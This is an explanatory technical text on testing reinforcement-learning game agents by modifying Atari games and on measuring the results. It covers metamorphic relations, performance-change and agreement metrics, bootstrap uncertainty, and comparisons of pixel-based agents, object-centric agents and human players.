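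After the push, the agent with internal memory still went to the correct end with an estimated probability of 0.996. For the agent without internal memory, the probability was 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand. This agent was wrong almost every time, as the researchers expected of an agent that was following the wall. It would have been right about half the time if the push had merely confused it. The researchers knew in advance which agent had no internal memory, so the experiment also served as a check on the test.

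Editing a game mid-episode needs care when the agent carries information from one step to the next. One way Atrey and colleagues tested whether an Amidar agent used the displayed score as a guide was to reset that score to zero every 5 to 20 steps. They warn that repeated edits like this would not work well on agents with internal memory, which may remember earlier edits. Even an agent without memory usually receives the last four screen images together. Just after an edit, some of those images still show the old state, so an object may seem to have jumped across the screen. To avoid this, a researcher can edit the game before play begins or replace all four images.

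### Automated tests and metamorphic relations

Software engineers have developed ways to generate such tests automatically. In policy testing, a test case is a situation from which the agent plays, and an oracle is a rule for deciding whether it passed. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) define a test case as a starting state and a key that fixes all the randomness in the game, so a policy that always chooses its most likely action produces the same episode every time.

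A test case shows something about an agent only if it can be solved. Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball in 72 directions, five degrees apart. A ball launched horizontally bounces between the side walls forever because the game has no gravity, so no agent can score. To filter out unsolvable cases, Betten and colleagues run several policies on each case and keep it only if at least one passes. The difficulty of a case is the share of policies that fail. With five policies, a state that four fail has a difficulty of 0.8, while a state that all five fail is scored 0 and discarded, even if a better policy could have passed it.

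*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for altering a game at its start or at any step, and describes several ways to choose the alterations. One of these, search-based testing, uses an optimisation method to look for starting states from which the agent fails, such as one where a spacecraft must land from unusually high up with little fuel. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but because the search targets failures, the number it finds does not estimate how often the agent fails in general.

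A single average can also be misleading. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the south of a room, then moved the reward elsewhere. The agent collected it with probability 0.986 in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. They recommend dividing the range of situations into parts and testing each separately.

All these tests need an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the agent behaved correctly. The oracle can be a safety rule, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes, but in many game positions nobody knows the best action. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a relation between two runs. *MetaSpace* (2026) applies the method to agents that move through space and illustrates it with a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of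 a number x, but does know that sin(x) = sin(π − x), so the program contains an error if it gives different answers for the two.

Gross and colleagues write a metamorphic relation for a program P as

r_in(x, y) ⇒ r_out(P(x), P(y)),

which means that whenever two inputs x and y stand in one relation, the outputs must stand in another. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) carries the idea over to agents, with states as inputs and actions as outputs. The equation for equivariance, π(g(s)) = g(π(s)), is a relation of this sort. If a Breakout agent moves left in some position and also moves left in the mirror image, at least one of the moves is wrong, unless both directions are equally good. A researcher can establish this without knowing which move is the mistake. Other relations fix only a direction: in an example from Gross and colleagues, a spacecraft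 landing under stronger gravity should use more thrust.

Passing a metamorphic test is weak evidence by itself. Gross and colleagues stress that satisfying the relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and that many relations are too trivial or loose to reveal faults.

### Designing a test with a mirrored Breakout board

A test of what an agent relies on starts with a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. Atrey and colleagues quote a published claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and ask how anyone could show this to be false. They recommend stating which feature of the game the hypothesis is about, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should result. The researcher then needs a rival explanation and a change to the game for which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

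Déletang and colleagues used a maze in which the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the side where the reward lay. They tested whether the agent went to the reward or followed the floor by varying the two independently. One agent went to the side that matched the floor about 99% of the time when they set the floor, but to the side of the reward only about half the time when they set the reward's position. An agent trained on all combinations followed the reward instead of the floor. Varying both cues showed what each agent relied on as well as what it ignored.

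A well-known claim about Breakout is that agents learn to aim at a gap in the wall of bricks, because a ball that gets through bounces around behind the wall and clears many bricks quickly. Suppose an agent has opened a gap on the right and keeps sending the ball there. It may be aiming at the gap, or it may send most balls to the right whatever the bricks look like, which would explain how the gap arose. A third possibility is that its shots depend only on how the ball approaches the paddle.

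The obvious test is to reflect the whole board, including the ball's direction of travel. But an agent that ignores the bricks and responds only to the ball would pass it, because the ball's approach is reflected too. The researcher also has to reflect the bricks without the ball and paddle, and the ball and paddle without the bricks. These are the predictions to write down before running the test:

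| Change | If the agent aims at the gap | If it always favours the right | If it responds only to the ball's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect everything | Ball goes left | Ball goes right | Ball goes left |
| Reflect only the bricks | Ball goes left | Ball goes right | Ball goes right |
| Reflect only the ball and paddle | Ball goes right | Ball goes right | Ball goes left |

Each explanation has a different column of results, so the three changes together can tell them apart. The researcher should also write down what ought to stay the same. Under all three explanations, the agent should return the ball about as often as before, as long as the walls and the paddle work symmetrically. The researcher also needs to decide how many shots to count and from how many starting positions, and to estimate how often a ball would enter the gap by chance.

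Someone playing differently could have opened the gap on the left, so the fully reflected board is reachable, though off-policy, and it is reasonable to expect a good agent to cope with it. In a related test, Tosch and colleagues left a single brick in an otherwise cleared column. Their agents hit the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like, which is evidence that those agents, at least, were not aiming.

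If the agent starts missing the ball after a reflection, the reflection has not tested any of the three explanations, since all three assume that the agent can still play. The researcher then needs a smaller change, such as shifting the bricks sideways by a few pixels, as Atrey and colleagues also did.

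## How are the results turned into a measure?

The mirrored Breakout test produces a count of shots to the left and right. To compare agents across many games, a researcher needs numbers that mean the same thing in each game. Most researchers use the change in score, since every game has a score, but some measures use the agent's actions or predictions.

### The change in score

Blüml and colleagues use a measure called performance change, which Delfosse and colleagues recommend for tests in JAXtari:

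PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

S is the agent's average score, R is a random player's average score, and the subscripts stand for the original and the modified game. Subtracting R removes the points that any player would get, which matters because a modification may let players score without skill.

Suppose an agent scores 400 in the original game, where random play scores 100, and 250 in the modified game, where random play scores 200. Its lead over random play shrinks from 300 points to 50, so PC = (50 − 300)/300 = −0.83. The raw score falls by only 37.5%, but random play would have earned 200 of the remaining 250 points.

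For an agent that beats random play in the original game, PC is 0 if its lead over random play stays the same in the modified game, 1 if the lead doubles, and −1 if the agent does no better than random play there. The absolute value in the denominator matters only for an agent that did worse than random play in the original game. Without it, a further decline would count as an improvement.

PC is unreliable when the agent's original lead over random play is small. Suppose an agent scores 110 in the original game and 150 in the modified one, and random play scores 100 in both. Then PC = (50 − 10)/10 = +4, an improvement of 400%, although the raw score rose by only 36%. PC would have been +9 if the original score had been 105, and +1.5 if it had been 120, so a few points of luck in the original game can change the result greatly. The largest value in a chart by Blüml and colleagues is 7,064%.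 A small original lead could produce this, but so could a modification that makes many more points available. Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting the original and modified scores alongside PC, which lets readers check whether the original lead was small.

Blüml and colleagues also report a human-normalised score, (A − R)/|H − R|, where A is the agent's score and H an expert's. The denominator doesn't depend on the agent, so a weak agent can't inflate the result. If an expert scores 600, the agent that went from 110 to 150 improves from 0.02 to 0.10. However, the expert scores come from the original games, so the measure compares an agent playing a modified game with people who played the original.

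Neither formula accounts for how well any agent could play the modified game. Witty and colleagues addressed this by training a benchmark agent on each of their modified versions of Amidar. The benchmark agent for boards with an extra line segment earned 94% of the reward that the ordinary agent earned in the ordinary game, while the one for boards with some enemies removed earned only 14%. Measured against that second benchmark, an ordinary agent whose reward also fell to 14% when those enemies were removed would show no loss. But a benchmark agent is useful only if it has learned its own version well, and this one may not have, since it is hard to see why fewer enemies would make the game so much harder.

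PC can be averaged with or without its sign. An agent with a PC of −0.8 in one modified game and +0.8 in another has a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 0.8. The signed average shows whether scores tend to fall, and the absolute average shows how far they move in either direction. Delfosse and colleagues found that signed PC was negative for most modifications and that absolute PC stayed well above zero, and concluded that agents consistently do worse. The signed results support this better than the absolute ones, because chance variation pushes absolute PC above zero even when a modification has no effect. If the errors in PC follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, absolute PC will average about 0.16 for an agent whose true change is zero.

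### What an unchanged score can hide

A PC of 0 means the score is unchanged, but the agent may still play differently. Freezing the opponent in Pong removes a cue to the ball's position and should also make the opponent easier to beat. An agent that partly relied on the cue might miss more balls but win more of the remaining rallies. If the two effects cancelled out, its PC would be 0.

An agent with a bad strategy can also keep its score when the game is modified. Suppose a researcher moves the ladders in Kangaroo to test whether an agent has learned to climb. An agent that stays on the bottom floor and punches monkeys for points will have a PC close to 0, so it will look more robust than an agent that climbs but sometimes misses a moved ladder.

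A measure based only on scores treats two ways of playing as equal whenever they earn the same reward, which is the problem modified games were meant to solve. Any fault in the reward also makes the measure faulty.

The game's score may not match the reward used in training. Delfosse and colleagues reduce every reward to −1, 0 or 1 during training, as is common. In Frostbite, catching a fish is worth 200 points and landing on a white ice floe in the first level is worth 10, but both count as 1 in training. If a modification makes fish harder to reach, an agent may lose much of its score but little of the reward it was trained to maximize.

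### Value estimate error

Many agents predict their future reward, and researchers can compare the prediction with what the agent then collects. Witty and colleagues define value estimate error in state s as

VEE(s) = v̂(s) − v_π(s),

where v̂(s) is the agent's estimate and v_π(s) is the reward it collects on average when it plays on from s. A positive error means that the agent expected too much.

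This is useful in states where no player could earn anything, because the reward there can't separate a good agent from a bad one. An agent that predicts 20 points in such a state, rather than zero, has still misjudged the position.

In ordinary Amidar, the agent's errors in predicting its reward were small and spread about evenly around zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, it always predicted more reward than it collected. The errors were largest where the agent collected the least reward, and Witty and colleagues concluded that choosing good actions is related to judging states correctly.

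The relationship between prediction error and reward is partly arithmetic. If an agent always predicts 20 points, and collects 20 in ordinary play but 5 after a change, its error rises by 15 because its reward fell by 15. Witty and colleagues also divided each error by the reward in the same condition, which strengthens the relationship. The consistent overestimates are better evidence, because they show that the predictions did not fall as much as the reward did.

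A small error doesn't mean that an agent plays well, since an agent may correctly predict that it is about to lose. The measure also requires access to the network's estimates, so it doesn't work for an agent that outputs only actions.

### Agreement between actions in matched states

Another approach is to ignore the reward and compare actions. The researcher collects n states s₁, …, s_n, applies the modification g to each, and records the agent's choice in both versions. Agreement is the share of pairs for which

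π(g(s_i)) = g(π(s_i)).

This is the condition for equivariance, with invariance as a special case. The researcher should compare only one decision per pair, because once the agent acts differently in the two versions, their later states no longer match.

High agreement can arise by chance. An agent that moves left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, whatever is on the screen, will choose the same move in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. One correction is (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), where "expected" is the agreement that the agent's overall action frequencies would produce by chance. For this agent, observed and expected agreement are both 82%, so its corrected agreement is 0.

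Some mismatches are harmless, such as those that occur while the ball in Pong is moving away, so a researcher can give more weight to states where the choice of action makes a large difference. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, HIGHLIGHTS, which identifies such states by large gaps between the estimated values of the available actions.

### Interventional robustness

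Agents trained in the same way can still turn out differently, because training involves chance. The random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices in a program, determines things like a network's initial weights. Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how similarly such agents act in modified states. They followed these steps for each training algorithm:

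1. Train eleven agents that differ only in their random seeds.
2. Let one agent play, and pick 30 states at random from its game.
3. Apply each modification to each state.
4. Record the actions of the other ten agents in every resulting state.
5. Calculate R = 1 − JSD/log₂N, where N is the number of agents and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much several probability distributions differ.

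If each agent always picks the same action in a given state, JSD equals −Σ p_a log₂ p_a, where p_a is the share of agents that choose action a. When all ten agents move left, JSD is 0 and R is 1. When five move left and five move right, JSD is 1 and R is 1 − 1/3.32, or 0.70. R reaches 0 only if the ten agents choose ten different actions. In a game with four actions, the agents disagree most when they split three, three, two and two, which gives an R of 0.41, so values from games with different numbers of actions are not directly comparable.

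Avery and colleagues tested eight algorithms with 88 modifications of Space Invaders, 70 of Amidar and 39 of Breakout. The table shows the average R in modified states of Space Invaders for three of the algorithms. Mnih and colleagues introduced DQN, Rainbow adds several later improvements to it, and VQN is a more basic form of Q-learning. The last column gives Avery and colleagues' rating of how well the agents played at the end of training.

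| Algorithm | R after 50,000 frames | R after 3 million | R after 10 million | Final play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.999 | 0.328 | 0.358 | Competent |
| Rainbow | 0.350 | 0.671 | 0.636 | Competent |
| VQN | 0.444 | 0.722 | 0.937 | Incompetent |

DQN agents agreed almost perfectly when they had barely been trained. Avery and colleagues found that algorithms with high R early in training produced agents that repeated one default action. As the agents improved, they began to choose different actions and R dropped. By the end of training, VQN agents agreed far more than DQN agents but played much worse.

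R describes a training procedure rather than an individual agent. It is well suited to Avery and colleagues' question of whether an explanation of one agent's behaviour will still hold after retraining, but it does not measure whether agents have learned how a game works. Ten Pong agents that all followed the opponent's paddle would agree with one another in modified games and all be wrong. Ten agents with different but equally good strategies would have a low R.

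Modification can even increase agreement. After 10 million frames, DQN agents in Amidar had an average R of 0.332 in the original states and 0.582 in the modified ones. The agents may have defaulted to the same behaviour in unfamiliar states. Witty and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their Amidar agent, which mostly stood still after the changes that reduced its performance most.

### Behaviour as a function from policies to numbers

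Rachum and colleagues propose a general definition. A behaviour measure is any function

m: Π → ℝ

that assigns a number to each policy, where Π is the set of policies and a larger number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For a self-driving car, they measure tailgating as the average of 1 − π(slower | o) over a fixed set of observations o in which the car ahead is close. The result is high if the policy rarely slows down in those situations.

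Since the observations are fixed in advance, the researcher only has to feed them to the policy and read off the probabilities. Nobody has to run the game, so luck during play adds no noise. Rachum and colleagues also give a measure for comparing two observations, P and Q:

m(π) = π(a | o_P) − π(a | o_Q).

In Pong, this could measure how much the agent relies on the opponent's paddle. The researcher keeps the ball and the agent's paddle in place, and puts the opponent's paddle high in o_P and low in o_Q. If the agent moves up with probability 0.9 in o_P and 0.2 in o_Q, then m = 0.7. The researcher then keeps the opponent's paddle in place, moves the ball, and calculates m again. Averaging each result over many positions shows how strongly each object affects the agent's choice, without using the score.

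The definition is broad enough to include measures based on score, since expected return is also a function from policies to numbers. It excludes interventional robustness, because R requires a group of policies. Its main benefit is that a researcher has to write down which observations and actions count as the behaviour.

Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the observations is difficult. One driving policy may start to overtake 20 metres behind another car and a second policy at 10 metres. A measure based only on observations at 20 metres would miss the second policy's overtaking. Overtaking also takes several actions at different times, so one observation can't capture it.

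They also warn that a policy may act arbitrarily on observations it never encounters, which complicates describing how an agent normally drives. Tests in modified games are designed to show how an agent acts on unfamiliar observations, but the results may not reveal any rule the agent follows in ordinary play.

### Scoring invariance together with sensitivity

A policy that always presses the same button has 100% agreement under changes that shouldn't matter, and ten copies of it have an R of 1. The correction for chance agreement doesn't help, because expected agreement is also 100% and the formula becomes 0/0. The barely trained DQN agents show that this can happen with real agents.

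The remedy is to also measure sensitivity, which is how often the agent switches to the right action when the right action changes. In the five-column game, each test begins with the ball and the opponent's paddle in the same column. To measure invariance, researchers move only the opponent's paddle and count how often the agent goes to the same column as before. To measure sensitivity, they move only the ball and count how often the agent goes to the ball's new column.

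| Policy | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the ball | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the opponent's paddle | 0% | 0% |
| Always goes to the middle column | 100% | 20% |
| Goes to a random column | 20% | 20% |

The policy that always goes to the middle column catches the ball by luck after a fifth of the moves. Sensitivity distinguishes it from the policy that follows the ball, which invariance alone can't do. Averaging the two numbers would be a mistake, because the middle-column policy would get 60%, the same as an agent that scored 60% on both. It is better to report them separately, or to use the lower one if a single number is needed.

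Researchers can measure sensitivity only where they know the right action in the modified state. Elsewhere, the agent's game score can serve as a rough substitute. A policy that never reacts to anything usually scores badly, so high agreement together with a good score rules out most constant policies.

### Averages and uncertainty

Both Blüml and colleagues and Delfosse and colleagues summarise results over many games with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. Suppose an agent has these PC values in eight modified games: −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, 0.1 and 4.0. The ordinary mean is 0.03, or almost no change. The interquartile mean drops the two lowest and two highest values and gives −0.55, which better describes what usually happened. Blüml and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean because a few extreme games often skew Atari scores. They also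 average the variants of each game first, so that a game with many variants does not dominate the result.

But the interquartile mean can also hide a shortcut. If an agent's PC is 0 in six modified games and −1 in two, the interquartile mean is 0. Those two games may be the only ones that removed the cue the agent relied on. Researchers looking for shortcuts therefore need the result for each modification as well as the mean.

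Both groups report uncertainty with 95% bootstrap intervals. The researcher draws a new sample at random from the existing results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary. After thousands of repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of the summaries. In a stratified bootstrap, the researcher draws separately from each subset of results, such as those from one game, so that every subset keeps its share of the sample.

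The bootstrap can't make up for a very small number of training runs. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with three random seeds. When the bootstrap resamples three results for one game, it has a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%) of drawing the lowest result three times, and the same chance of drawing the highest three times. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end, so the interval for the mean runs from the lowest result to the highest. Such a range contains the true median only 75% of the time, because there is a one in four chance that all three runs fall on the same side of it. Intervals that combine 15 games are more trustworthy because they use 45 training runs.

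Playing more episodes does not solve the problem. Ten episodes from each of three agents are 30 results, but they contain information about only three training runs. The standard error of the average is

√(σ_a²/k + σ_e²/(kn)),

where k is the number of trained agents, n the number of episodes each one plays, σ_a the standard deviation between agents and σ_e the standard deviation between episodes of the same agent. Let σ_a be 0.3 and σ_e be 0.5 on some common scale. Three agents with ten episodes each give a standard error of 0.20. A researcher who treats the 30 episodes as independent gets 0.11, which is far too confident. With a thousand episodes per agent the error is still 0.17, but ten agents with three episodes each bring it down to 0.13.

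The number of networks a researcher needs to test depends on the claim. Testing a single network over many episodes or states can show that this network relies on a shortcut, but showing that a training method tends to produce the shortcut requires many separately trained networks. Papers should also specify what "seed" means. Blüml and colleagues mention three evaluation seeds per agent in one place and three separately trained agents in another. An evaluation seed changes only the randomness in the test games, so testing one network with three evaluation seeds doesn't measure how training varies.

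For the human players in their study, Blüml and colleagues calculated an interquartile mean for each person and then averaged these means, so everyone counted equally, however many episodes they played. The same procedure works for agents, with one interquartile mean per trained network.

### Separating the factors

A change in score may depend on the training method, the modification, or the combination of the two. Analysis of variance divides the total variation in the results among these sources. Suppose a researcher trains some agents on pixels and others on lists of objects, tests all of them under two modifications, and gets these average changes in human-normalised score (the numbers are invented):

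| Agent's input | New colours | New ball speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| List of objects | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The overall average is −0.5. The squared differences between the four results and this average add up to 0.36. Of this total, 0.16 comes from the type of input, 0.04 from the modification and 0.16 from their interaction, the part that neither factor explains alone. The object-based agents do better by 0.4 on average, but the whole advantage comes from the test with new colours. A researcher who reported only the average might wrongly conclude that lists of objects also help with a faster ball.

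To judge whether such differences could be due to chance, the researcher compares them with the variation among agents trained in the same way. The analysis must also account for each agent appearing in both columns, since two results from one network are not independent. PC is a poor choice for this analysis if some agents barely beat random play in the original game, because a few very large values would dominate the squared differences.

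## How do agents and people perform when a game is changed?

Agents trained on a single game usually score much lower when a researcher changes the game, often even when the change makes it easier for people. The size of the drop depends heavily on the agent and the change. Nearly all the agents in these experiments are small neural networks that have played only one game. In JAXtari, for example, Delfosse and colleagues use a standard network design for Atari games with about 1.7 million adjustable weights. The results may not hold for large models trained on many kinds of data.

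### Early experiments in Amidar

Witty and colleagues trained an agent to play Amidar for about 50 million actions, until its reward stopped rising. The agent was an advanced version of DQN for its time, but it lost most of its reward when they filled in one line segment. It did worst with filled segments and with a new starting position for the player. In both cases it mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had crossed one segment.

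An agent can score well in ordinary Amidar without being prepared for such changes. The player and the enemies always start in the same places and the game involves no chance, so learning one good route is enough. To give their agents more varied experience, Witty and colleagues trained two of them with random actions at the start of every game, 30 for one agent and 50 for the other. The agent with 50 random actions collected almost twice as much reward as the ordinary agent, both when it took over from human players and in all five kinds of edited game. When the researchers moved an enemy along its path, this agent did nearly as well as one trained entirely on games with that change.

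Other changes to training mattered less. Agents with smaller networks did somewhat better on the edited boards. Agents whose training was stopped early also did somewhat better there, but they scored lower in the ordinary game.

The random openings made the policy less brittle, but they may not have taught the network more about the game in general. Witty and colleagues tested this by freezing the layers that process the image and retraining the others for 25 million steps against enemies that moved by different rules. The agents that coped best with edited boards did not consistently adapt best to the new enemies, as they should have if the frozen layers had learned a reusable representation of the game.

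These failures do not show that reinforcement learning in general cannot cope with small changes. Witty and colleagues point to Schema Networks, which Kansky and colleagues introduced in 2017. This system is given the game already divided into objects and learns a causal model of how they affect one another. Its skill at Breakout carried over to variants of the game. The Amidar agent had to work from pixels, and in 2018 nobody had yet shown that a deep network trained from pixels could generalise as well.

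### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml and colleagues tested many more agents and games in 2025, and concentrated on simplifications. They compared six kinds of pixel-based agent. Four were DQN and its descendants C51, M-DQN and i-DQN, and the other two were PPO and IMPALA, which learn a policy directly. Most were publicly available agents trained by other researchers, but the team trained the PPO agents itself. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games. Without further training, they then played 17 games and one to four HackAtari versions of each, for 30 episodes per version. The full list has 32 modified versions, although the researchers give the number as 30 in one place.

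Every kind of agent scored much lower on average in the modified games. On the human-normalised scale, where 0 is random play and 1 is expert play, the average fell by 0.5 for IMPALA and by at least 1.0 for each of the other pixel-based agents. IMPALA's average stayed above expert level.

The researchers also had people play 15 of the games, each with one modification. The table gives average scores before and after the change for nine of them.

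| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player turned red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Pong: opponent freezes after its shot | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
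| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| River Raid: firing restricted | 2,407 → 13,223 | 14,030 → 757 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

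Changing a game's colours could lower scores as much as changing its rules. In Boxing, agents that had been winning easily fell to about the level of random play when the player was turned red. A red paddle and ball had a similar effect in Breakout, but when the researchers turned the bricks red instead, PPO scored 413, compared with 391 in the original game. The PPO agents received greyscale images, so they apparently depended on the brightness of the paddle and ball and hardly at all on that of the bricks. In River Raid, a new colour scheme reduced PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, well below the 1,476 that random play earned in the same version.

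When the shields in Space Invaders were shifted by three pixels, DQN lost almost nine tenths of its score, although the rules stayed the same and people often fail to notice the change. A one-pixel shift reduced its score by two thirds, to 1,314 points.

The agents that scored zero in Kangaroo did so because the modified version has no monkeys to punch for points. It has no coconuts either, so the player can climb to the joey undisturbed, and people scored five times as much as before. Most agents also scored close to nothing in Seaquest after the researchers removed the enemies. Plenty of points were still available, since people's average rose from 2,626 to 12,192.

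One modified version of Freeway stops the cars, which should make crossing the road easy. IMPALA and the human players scored about 35 in this version, but DQN never got across. The scores also depended on exactly where the cars were stopped. In a second version, with the cars stopped at the edge, IMPALA scored only 11, while M-DQN scored 40, up from less than 1 in the first. Either version alone would have given a misleading comparison of IMPALA and M-DQN. Blüml and colleagues used only the first version to compare agents with people.

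IMPALA lost more than half its score, measured relative to random play, on 10 of the 15 games. One of the ten was Bowling, which the researchers modified to leave only the top two pins standing. IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scored 90 in the modified game, so IMPALA's score relative to random play fell. On the other five games, IMPALA lost less than a third of its score or improved. The largest gain was in Asterix, where its score rose from 3,543 to 240,218 when the player's character became Obelix. Random play rose only from 219 to 2,063.

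### The human players

The researchers recruited their players through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The players were 18 to 73 years old and were not selected for skill at video games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes with scores recorded, and then played the modified version for 15 minutes. They earned £7 plus a bonus of up to £3 based on their scores. Afterwards, the researchers asked them what they thought had changed.

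Of the 160 people who finished the study, Blüml and colleagues excluded those who skipped a phase, clearly stopped playing or reported technical problems, which left 128. Elsewhere they give the number of players as 134 without explaining the difference. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main pattern, but with 128 people on 15 games, each game had only eight or nine players. They describe the paper as a preprint on their project page.

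People's average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, from 269 to 242. In this game the player robs banks from a car, and the modification turns two of the banks into police cars that chase it. All the pixel-based agents tested on this version scored zero. Ms. Pac-Man was the only game in which people lost a substantial part of their score. Relative to random play, they lost 37% in the new maze, while the agents lost between 67% and 98%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players may have been tired or may also have learned safe paths that worked only in the original maze.

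Some of the 13 increases are better supported than others. In Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest, the 95% interval for the modified game lies entirely above the interval for the original. In the other seven games the intervals overlap, and in Breakout the score rose only from 8 to 10 points. Overlap does not rule out a real improvement. Each person played both versions, so comparing each person's two scores would be a more sensitive test than comparing group averages.

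People began with much lower scores than most agents and always played the modified version second, so their percentage changes in score are hard to compare directly with the agents'. But in Bank Heist, Kangaroo and River Raid, people scored lower than every pixel-based agent in the original game and higher than all of them in the modified version. The people were beginners with less than an hour of practice, while the agents had trained for 200 million frames.

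### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If agents fail because they rely on irrelevant details of the picture, giving them the objects directly might help. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents of this kind, all trained with PPO. Some received simplified images, such as binary masks, which show the objects as plain shapes on an empty background, or planes, which put the objects in separate image layers. Others received a list of objects with their positions and sizes. OC-NN agents fed this list to an ordinary neural network, while SCoBots, the readable agents that had first revealed the Pong shortcut, used decision trees.

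| Game and change | Pixels | Binary mask | Planes | OC-NN | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid: new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 | 7,990 → 8,042 | 2,175 → 2,175 | 2,230 → 2,230 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Boxing: fighters swap positions | 99 → 57 | 96 → −65 | 97 → 37 | 87 → −35 | 51 → 63 |
| Pong: opponent freezes after its shot | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
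| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 4,227 → 548 | 6,211 → 294 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |

The colour changes had almost no effect on these agents, largely because the researchers built them with networks that receive only shapes or positions, without colour. The agents therefore did not have to learn that colour is irrelevant.

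The object-centric agents coped less well with changes to the rules or the layout. They all did badly in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze and scored zero in Seaquest without enemies. When the two boxers swapped positions, three of the four object-based agents in the table did worse than the agent that worked from pixels. Pong shows why a list of objects is not enough. OC-NN received the ball's exact position, yet its score dropped from 19 to −20, nearly the worst possible, when the opponent froze. The list also included the opponent's paddle, and nothing in its format indicates which object matters.

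SCoBots' performance fell the least. Their losses were below 30% on 9 of the 15 games, and their average on the human-normalised scale fell by only 0.2. But they also started from lower scores. They scored 21 points in ordinary Breakout, compared with 391 for the pixel-based PPO agent, and zero in Kangaroo both before and after the change. They still lost more than 80% of their lead over random play in Bank Heist, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. Their success in Pong should not be credited to the decision tree alone, since earlier SCoBots that had the opponent in their object list failed when it became invisible.

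The comparison between kinds of input is not entirely even, because the agents with masks and planes trained for 40 million frames, a fifth as many as the pixel-based agents. It is also unclear which network the pixel-based PPO agent used. Blüml and colleagues say in their main text that every agent except IMPALA used the older standard design, but in their appendix they describe the PPO network as similar to IMPALA's. If the two networks were similar, the large difference between the PPO and IMPALA agents would be evidence against their conclusion that an agent's architecture influences robustness more than its training algorithm does.

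An agent can also receive pixels and objects together. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues study this in *Do object channels improve robustness in deep reinforcement learning?* (2026). Delfosse and colleagues list the combination among current approaches to robustness, but add that such approaches do not identify which assumptions about the game an agent has learned.

### The same kind of test in rewritten games

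Some of these failures might have come from unintended effects of HackAtari's memory edits. The JAXtari experiments by Delfosse and colleagues are a useful check because they don't use such edits. The team trained PPO agents with three random seeds on 15 games, eight of which were not in the 2025 study. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, or 40 million frames, and then played each modified version ten times.

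Scores fell on most of the modifications, including simplifications. In several games, pixel-based agents failed when only the images of the objects were changed. The earlier finding extends to new games, newly trained agents and different software. However, several of the same researchers worked on both studies, and no people played the JAXtari versions, so there are no human scores to confirm which changes make a game easier.

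A difference in training may have made the JAXtari agents more fragile. In the 2025 tests, the game ignored the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeated its previous action. PPO agents had also trained under this rule, so they had to learn to recover from moves they did not choose. Delfosse and colleagues switched the rule off for the JAXtari agents. The Amidar agents became more robust when random actions gave them more varied experience, so agents trained without such disturbances might cope less well with changes. The two studies differ in too many other ways for us to isolate this effect by comparing them. A direct test would now be quick, because an agent can train for 100 million steps in JAXtari in less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

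### Planning programs

Some game-playing programs work out their moves during play and need little or no training. Many have competed in General Video Game AI, a competition that began in 2014 and tests programs on games their developers have not seen. A planning agent in this competition uses a forward model to copy the current state of the game and try out actions on the copy (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018, *General Video Game AI*). It has 40 milliseconds to choose each move. The forward model follows the rules of the game being played, so if the rules change, the agent's predictions change with them.

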